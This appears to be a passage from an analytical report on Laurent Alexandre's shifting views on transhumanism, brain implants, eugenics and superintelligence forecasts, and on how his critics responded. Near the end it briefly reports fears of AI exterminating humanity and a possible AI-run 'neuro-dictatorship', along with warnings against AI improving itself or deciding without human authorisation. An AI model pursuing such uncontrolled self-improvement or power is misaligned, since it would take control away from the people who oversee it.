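By late 2017 Alexandre himself was saying that it was Musk who aimed to join AI to the brain. He told Miailhe that brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer, would "radically accelerate" AI over the next 20 years. He named Neuralink, Musk's new start-up, and said Musk believed that only a "mixed brain", part neurons and part machine, could survive. He did not mention any Google project. The article for pharmacists, which attributes the same aim to Google, is undated but probably earlier, since it doesn't mention Neuralink. If so, Alexandre later repeated the forecast with Neuralink in place of Google.

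He said the devices would travel through the blood vessels of the neck, so surgeons would not have to open the skull. They would settle between the vessels and the neurons, boost the neurons and give them access to databases or the cloud. Neuralink's surgeons, by contrast, drill through the skull to implant electrodes, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

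According to Oreskovic, roughly a dozen people have Neuralink's implant, though that figure may be out of date. The implants let patients paralyzed by spinal cord injuries control a computer by thought. This is a remarkable medical device, but it restores an ability the patients had lost and doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Implants also haven't accelerated AI so far. The advances since 2017 came from more computing power, more data and better training methods.

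Jacq also mentions Facebook's plans for direct communication between brains and computers, and eventually between one brain and another. So by 2017 at least two prominent American technology leaders had publicly taken up the aim that Alexandre had attributed to Google.

In 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company developing a brain interface. It has raised 27 million dollars, a tiny sum by Google's standards. Subsense wants patients to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then steer the particles, stimulate neurons and read their activity. When the company announced Kurzweil's role, it showed a non-working mock-up of the cap. It is still testing parts of the system, some of them on mice, and Oreskovic describes the technology as years away, if it ever leaves the laboratory.

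This is the closest thing in this story to the nanorobots predicted for 2035, but it is still quite far from them. The particles are not robots, and no one has yet tried the full system in a person. Subsense hopes to begin with medical uses and sell to consumers later. Even if everything goes well, nine years is very little time to get from tests in mice to a device that healthy people would put in their brains for a faster internet connection.

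### Could Google move a mind into a computer?

Mind uploading rests on the idea that the brain is a kind of computer. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, Rey says that Alexandre likes to call it "a computer made of meat". Rey, who calls Alexandre a propagandist, objects that people built computers, then compared the brain to them, then forgot that it was a comparison. Once they take the comparison literally, it seems natural that a brain could be plugged into a machine and upgraded like one.

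Even if the comparison is right, someone would have to read the contents of a brain before copying them. *Machines of Loving Grace* points out that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living human brain, or how to build an AI that could use them to simulate a dead person's conversation perfectly. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a detailed map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. A whole brain is roughly a million times larger, and a map of dead tissue does not show what the neurons were doing.

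The largest public attempt to simulate a human brain was Europe's Human Brain Project. According to Jacq, it began in 2013 with more than 100 institutions and a planned budget of 1.2 billion euros over ten years. The next year, over 800 scientists signed an open letter that called it unfeasible and a poor use of money, and its leaders had to reorganise it. The project aimed to understand the brain and never offered to preserve anyone's mind.

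A computer that behaves exactly like someone may be only a copy, in which case the original person still dies. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed Kurzweil's views beside a related objection to merging with AI from the philosopher Susan Schneider. Schneider argues that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Kurzweil answers that going beyond our limits is what makes us human: "We expand how we think." But this doesn't answer the objection, since Schneider is asking whether the same person would be there to enjoy the result.

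The "ultimate objective" is the weakest part of Alexandre's account. Kurzweil dreamed of mind uploading and, according to Jacq, hoped for it by 2045, but Alexandre gave no reason to think Google had made it a goal.

### Alexandre's dates for superintelligence

Alexandre's forecasts about AI have become much more urgent:

| When he spoke | What he expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, after Calico's launch in 2013 | The transistor overtakes the human brain in 40 years | 2053 or later |
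| January 2017 | Nothing like *Terminator* before 2035, citing LeCun | After 2035 |
| About late 2017 | Hostile AI could emerge in "20 years, 200 years or 2,000 years" | 2037 to 4017 |
| November 2026 | AI surpasses nearly all humans in intelligence | 2027 |

These four estimates concern different things. An AI could be more intelligent than any human and still be harmless, so his range for hostile AI does not contradict an early date for superior intelligence. In 2017 he also told Miailhe that experts had never disagreed so much about any technology, and his range of 20 to 2,000 years amounts almost to an admission that he had no idea.

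The comparison with the 40-year forecast is fairer, because both concern how capable machines are. In that forecast, machines overtake the human brain in the 2050s at the earliest, later than Kurzweil's singularity, so Alexandre was then more cautious than Kurzweil, whose ideas he was spreading. By November 2026 he had brought the date forward by at least a quarter of a century. He said in an interview that AI should surpass "almost all" humans in 2027, although the summary published with it omitted "almost". He also said that superintelligence would arrive during the next French president's term, which runs from 2027 to 2032.

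Alexandre pointed to mathematics, where AI had begun to outdo researchers who once said it could never solve high-level problems. This is good evidence, and it was reasonable for him to change his mind as the machines improved. Hassabis and Legg have been expecting general AI on a similar timescale. But Alexandre's new date depends on what he means by intelligence, since a system can outdo mathematicians at proofs and still fail at tasks that most people find easy.

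## Did Alexandre admire Silicon Valley's transhumanists or warn against them?

Alexandre did both, often in the same interview. He rejected the label "transhumanist", mocked Kurzweil and warned that Silicon Valley might manipulate people's brains. But he also defended human enhancement, admired the American technology companies and wanted Europe to build its own. Since 2023 his warnings have been mostly about AI and no longer centre on Google.

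### Four attitudes

His statements show distance, warning, admiration and a belief that the outcome is inevitable:

| Attitude | What he said | When |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The "barbarians" of new technology will take power over medicine | Undated, after 2013 |
| Distance | Kurzweil's ideas about genetics have no scientific basis | November 2014 |
| Warning | "How far will we let Silicon Valley manipulate our brain?" | Undated, probably before late 2017 |
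| Warning | Giving power to AI would be extremely dangerous | November 2026 |
| Admiration | The American giants are "excellent" and Europeans are "useless" | About late 2017 |
| Inevitability | No collective movement is likely to stop humanity from taking control of its own biology | 2011 |
| Inevitability | GAFA is shaping tomorrow's humanity, whether Besnier likes it or not | 2016 |
| Inevitability | Science creates as many problems as it solves, but probably nobody can stop it | June 2018 |

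Alexandre voiced enthusiasm and criticism during the same period, rather than moving slowly from one to the other. In the interview in which Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that he was distancing himself from transhumanist ideas, he predicted that people would soon commonly live to 200. He also told its readers that doctors would become vassals of big data. In 15 or 20 years, he said, they would do the work of nurses and sign prescriptions written by machines, and he blamed them for not having seen it coming. Even "barbarians" is less hostile than it sounds, because French start-up circles then used the word for young companies that overrun old industries.

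His warning in *Le Quotidien du Pharmacien* has a similar weakness. He said that people must not end up in a world halfway between *1984*, *Brave New World*, *Minority Report* and *Gattaca*. But he had just said that our children might want brain implants, much as we now accept IVF, epidurals and the contraceptive pill, which people once condemned. If those objections faded because they were mistaken, readers have little reason to take his seriously.

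The admiration is easier to interpret. Alexandre told Miailhe that Europeans were "digital toads" because Europe had protected its consumers instead of building an industry, and because it had 28 sets of laws and 28 data regulators. He did not blame a world conspiracy or cheating by GAFAMI (GAFA plus Microsoft and IBM). He ridiculed Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, for boasting that he had no smartphone. He also complained that when the French discuss Google, they mainly ask where it pays its taxes, and said the real challenge was to have European GAFAMI.

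Alexandre wanted Europe to have its own companies that collect data and build AI, though he wasn't asking for a European campaign against death. His main complaint was that Americans held the power. He would hardly have wanted a European copy of Google's project if he had thought the whole project was wrong.

### The argument with Besnier

Alexandre explained his own values most fully in his 2016 book with Besnier. In the prologue, the two agree that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, then argue about whether people should improve the human species.

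Alexandre's first example is age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina and which he says one French person in three will develop. Electronic implants, stem cells or gene therapy may one day treat it, and he asks why we should refuse them. Besnier wouldn't refuse them, but he asks whether we must therefore accept everything we are able to do. He quotes the physicist Dennis Gabor's maxim that whatever is technically feasible is worth doing, whatever the ethical consequences.

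Alexandre replies that "we will go further because we will be able to" ("parce que nous le pourrons"). He expects the line between repairing people and augmenting them to disappear, and says a vaccinated person is already augmented. He asks whether the authorities in 2080 will imprison blind people who want an artificial retina that works better than a normal eye.

The retina example is a good argument against banning all enhancement, since an adult who chooses sharper sight harms nobody. But Besnier had asked what we should do, and the answer "because we will be able to" only predicts what we will do. The example also doesn't help much with embryos, which cannot choose.

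Besnier says "improving the species" has an older and discredited name, eugenics. Alexandre agrees that France is already on a "eugenic slide". By his figures, 97% of Down's syndrome pregnancies end in a medical abortion, and he says he does not treat this as trivial. He expects cheap DNA sequencing to extend the same screening to thousands of diseases, using only a sample of the mother's blood. Parents who use IVF will then be able to pick the best embryo instead of only rejecting a sick one. He calls the return of eugenics a political bomb that went unnoticed, "et je m'en désole" ("and I am sorry about it").

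Alexandre soon treats it as a contest that France might lose. He says the French are "ultra-bioconservative", meaning strongly opposed to altering human biology except to treat disease. Only 13% of them approve of raising children's IQ by intervening on the fetus, compared with 38% of Indians and 39% of Chinese. He cites an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that embryo selection could raise a country's IQ by 60 points within a few decades. He concludes that eugenic countries would quickly become "the masters".

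Besnier finds this "fetishisation" of IQ archaic because it reduces people to what can be measured or calculated. He is not against technology, and calls both himself and Alexandre moderns. He bases his case on Plato's version of the Prometheus myth, in which fire and technical skill were not enough for humans to survive together, so Zeus also had to send them the art of politics. Besnier understands this art as language for deciding what to do with their tools.

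Alexandre replies that GAFA is redefining what a human being is, whether we like it or not. This doesn't answer the objection from Besnier, who wants people to decide together. If a few companies are already deciding for them, Besnier's demand is more urgent.

### Does predicting a winner mean supporting it?

Alexandre can expect eugenics and still regret it, just as a person can expect a party to win an election and still vote against it. How he wants people to respond to the future he predicts is better evidence of his views than the prediction itself.

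In 2011 Alexandre justified the prediction with history. *Malédiction des objets absents* (Dorthe, 2019), a doctoral thesis based on years of fieldwork among French transhumanists, quotes him as saying that humanity has been on this path since it learned to control fire. Later he relied more on competition, arguing that if one country enhances its children and gains power, the rest have to follow.

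In June 2018, Alexandre debated Jacques Testart, a biologist who helped to bring about France's first IVF birth, for the weekly La Vie. According to Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), Alexandre wanted large-scale investment in new technologies so as not to fall behind countries that were already spending heavily on biotechnology. Testart answered that in a race to the edge, falling behind may help you survive. This is a strong reply, because fear of falling behind justifies the investment only if the technologies lead to something worth having.

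They also disagreed about embryo selection. Alexandre separated "negative" eugenics, in which doctors examine an embryo's DNA before deciding whether to implant it, from "positive" eugenics, in which they choose among several embryos or alter their DNA. Testart said embryo selection does both at once. He seems right about the usual case, since a clinic that ranks ten embryos to pick the best also rejects the worst.

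Testart called transhumanism an "infantile ideology" that ignored the natural world. He expected most of its promises to fail but still affect society, and he wanted the United Nations to organise citizens' conventions that could set legally binding limits. Alexandre did not think anyone could stop science, and he doubted that politicians could manage such a slow process. He said that governments like France's think 15 days ahead, while China's thinks 50 years ahead and the technology giants think a thousand years ahead.

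Yet he had himself asked for limits. In a debate with Jean-Marie Le Méné, who has written a book on the "first victims" of transhumanism, he said that transhumanists "are eugenists". He called for international regulation to prevent "transhumanist nomadism", according to Gènéthique's *Transhumanism*, presumably meaning that people would travel to whichever country allowed what they wanted. If such rules could work, the outcome is not inevitable. He might reply, without contradicting himself, that only a worldwide rule would work and that rival states will never agree to one.

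In practice he usually recommended joining the race. He told Miailhe that democracy would not survive today's gaps in IQ and that education alone would not close them, so people would use technology to raise their intelligence. He supported enhancement as a policy and did not just predict it, though he regretted some of what he thought it would bring.

### What transhumanists thought of him

Dorthe reports that members of the Association Française Transhumaniste warmly received Alexandre's first book, *La Mort de la mort*, because it covered many of their favourite subjects. The abbreviation NBIC appears 142 times in just over 400 pages. The book borrows heavily from Kurzweil but mentions him by name only three times, twice as the "pope of transhumanism". Within weeks Alexandre was more visible in the media than the association had become in years of work, but he vigorously denied belonging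 to the movement.

The association's president, Marc Roux, did not accept the denial. In a January 2017 talk, *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre*, given nine days after Alexandre appeared before parliament, Roux (2017) listed him and Google's leaders among the "convinced" transhumanists who avoid the word because of its bad reputation. Roux offered no proof of anyone's motives, and a movement with little more than a hundred members had an obvious reason to claim famous sympathisers. But activists were not the only ones to read Alexandre this way. In a book review, Deprez (2020) called *La Mort de la mort* a classic of French transhumanist literature.

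Roux did not much like the book's title. He said the "death of death" can only be a slogan that some transhumanists use to attract attention. He argued that a mind that depends on a finite physical object can never be certain of lasting for ever, so absolute immortality is a religious idea rather than a materialist one. His association called itself "technoprogressive" and gave priority to public health, the environment and equality.

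Roux also noticed that French commentators were so fascinated by the power of GAFA that they spoke of radical transhumanism with a mixture of love and hate. The description suits Alexandre well, though Roux wasn't referring to him in particular.

Dorthe calls Alexandre an "ambiguous" figure and his relations with the French movement "very complicated". He also thinks Alexandre's part in the public debate has been "devastating", because it keeps people arguing over slogans and simple oppositions. Alexandre's exchange with Besnier partly supports this. Besnier said he wanted to escape the confrontation between bioconservatives and technoprogressives, and Alexandre insisted that the confrontation was real.

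### What his critics said

Some of the harshest criticism came from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that opposes what it sees as the rule of technology over human life. In February 2015 it published an account of TransVision, the conference that Roux's association had held in Paris the previous November. The account is hardly neutral, since its narrator is a melancholy cyborg from 2211 and it makes fun of the speakers' clothes and faces, but it gives a detailed version of Alexandre's talk.

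In this version, Alexandre compared Kurzweil to Rika Zaraï, a popular singer who became known for promoting herbal remedies. He called the idea of gaining 200 years of life expectancy a swindle at best, and said that false hopes would discredit people who believed in progress. He then said, "I am not a bioconservative." He considered augmenting people and making them immortal praiseworthy, but warned that the revolution might escape our control.

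The narrator asks, "What is he playing at?" In October 2012 Alexandre had told a TEDx audience that he was personally convinced some of them would live for a thousand years, and he had repeated the idea in the press as recently as July 2014. He also told doctors that living to 200 would soon be ordinary, which conflicts with the possible defence that he was rejecting a sudden rise in average lifespan and not very long lives for a lucky few. He was probably adjusting his message to his listeners, and voiced scepticism because the room was full of believers.

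Pièces et main d'œuvre credited Alexandre with admitting that people would have no real choice about augmenting themselves. Other speakers said that nobody would be forced to do it. The group replied that when a whole society reorganises itself around a technology, those who refuse it are shut out. Alexandre said that 28% of Americans were willing to select a more intelligent baby, and that the others would not hold out for long unless they wanted their children to become servants.

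*M. Picq fait de la prospective*, by Pièces et main d'œuvre, names Alexandre alongside Kurzweil and raises a different objection. It argues that turning ourselves into machines so that machines cannot rule us is like jumping into a river to avoid the rain. It also sees no reason why machines intelligent enough to rule us would care whether humans survived. Alexandre had an answer to part of this. He told Miailhe that AI would probably not share human values for ever, and that it would be suicidal for people to specialise in kindness and leave everything else to machines. This explains why he wanted stronger human brains, but not why a brain full of electronics would remain human in the sense he wanted to protect.

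Scientists criticised him too. *Transhumanisme*, an opinion article in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, called him a "zealous apostle" of the movement. The centre notes that such articles do not represent its position. The article mainly dismisses transhumanism as fantasy, because research on ageing is real but nowhere near enough to make people live for centuries. It goes too far in calling all transhumanist predictions false, because nobody can yet know whether a forecast for 2045 is wrong. It also says that AI will remain a tool and that people fear being overtaken by it because they misunderstand human intelligence. That judgement looks much weaker now than the article's doubts about immortality.

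The article also raises the concern that only the rich could afford enhancement. In the 2023 edition of *La Guerre des intelligences*, Alexandre replies that the state should make levelling out differences in intelligence an "obsession", which would produce an "ultra-egalitarian society". His proposal relies partly on genetic selection, and therefore on intelligence being heritable. In Le Monde in April 2018, the geneticist Axel Kahn and 20 other researchers had attacked his statements about the heritability of intelligence. Kahn called him an "ardent" champion of transhumanism who praised it in nearly an article a week, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*.

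### Did he have a business interest?

Alexandre had a financial interest in genomics. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Transhumanisme*, from May 2015, called him a wheeler-dealer urologist with a column in Le Monde and a sequencing company, DNAVision. According to Le Quotidien du médecin, he bought the company after receiving about 70 million euros from the sale of Doctissimo, and he also invested in start-ups. He told doctors that they would soon need everyone's genome and told politicians to free the market in data, so he stood to gain if they believed him.

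But his financial interest was less direct than it looks. Alexandre assured Dorthe in January 2013 that DNAVision did not sell tests to the public. It worked for drug companies, health services and researchers, so a reader excited by his books had nothing to buy from it. In *La Mort de la mort* he said that consumer DNA tests raised more questions than they answered. He didn't hide the company either, since the doctors' newspaper mentioned it in its interview with him.

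The CNRS article describes a broader "economy of promises", in which investors pay now for promised cures and immortality, and a "marketing of fear". This description may fit Alexandre's work as a paid speaker and columnist better than his laboratory. Audiences will pay to hear about an astonishing future whether the speaker welcomes or dreads it, and Alexandre could offer both views.

His critics sometimes helped spread the story. In the same text, Pièces et main d'œuvre gives "the death of death" as Calico's slogan, but the phrase was the title of Alexandre's own book.

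### From Google to OpenAI

By 2023 the companies in his account had changed. In *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT*, Alexandre writes that controlling ChatGPT gives OpenAI and Microsoft enormous power. He cites a forecast by the head of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, that AI will be a million times more powerful than ChatGPT within ten years. He presents Elon Musk as the owner of Neuralink and the founder of a rival AI company. He still discusses Google, but mostly as one of the platforms that collect people's data and filter what they see. The aim he describes has also changed, from ending death to dominating the world through AI.

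Olivier Jehin, who reviewed the book for the news service Agence Europe, found it generally favourable to transhumanism but critical of its extremes. According to Jehin, Alexandre thinks people will need implants or genetic selection to keep up with AI, and seems to prefer selection for now. Alexandre is harsher about Europe, which he describes as a victim of the powers dividing up the century rather than one of them.

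The book describes three possible futures, all unpleasant. In one, voters choose a party that rejects the technology, and their country falls behind. In another, nations and religions compete to raise their people's intelligence. The third is a "neuro-dictatorship" run by technology giants, autocrats or eventually a conscious AI. Alexandre was therefore warning that the kind of company he had called excellent might one day rule people through their brains.

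On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will exterminate humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Developpez.com's *Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité* (2026). Two days later Alexandre was one of five contributors to a long discussion of fears of human extinction, Atlantico's *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026). Its headline mentions Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google.

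In an interview that November, Alexandre said that, from a rational point of view, AI could govern better than politicians, just as it already treats patients better than doctors in some fields. But he said giving it power would be "extremely dangerous", because it is like an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He proposed that people should not let AI improve itself without control or make decisions without their authorisation.

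These limits are more specific than anything he had asked of Google. They are also hard to reconcile with his 2023 book, in which he expected increasingly autonomous robot soldiers and called the campaign against killer robots suicidal. He also did not say who would enforce the limits. He had told Miailhe that competition between companies and between states made it impossible to halt AI research, and any laboratory that let its system improve itself unchecked would gain an advantage in that same competition.
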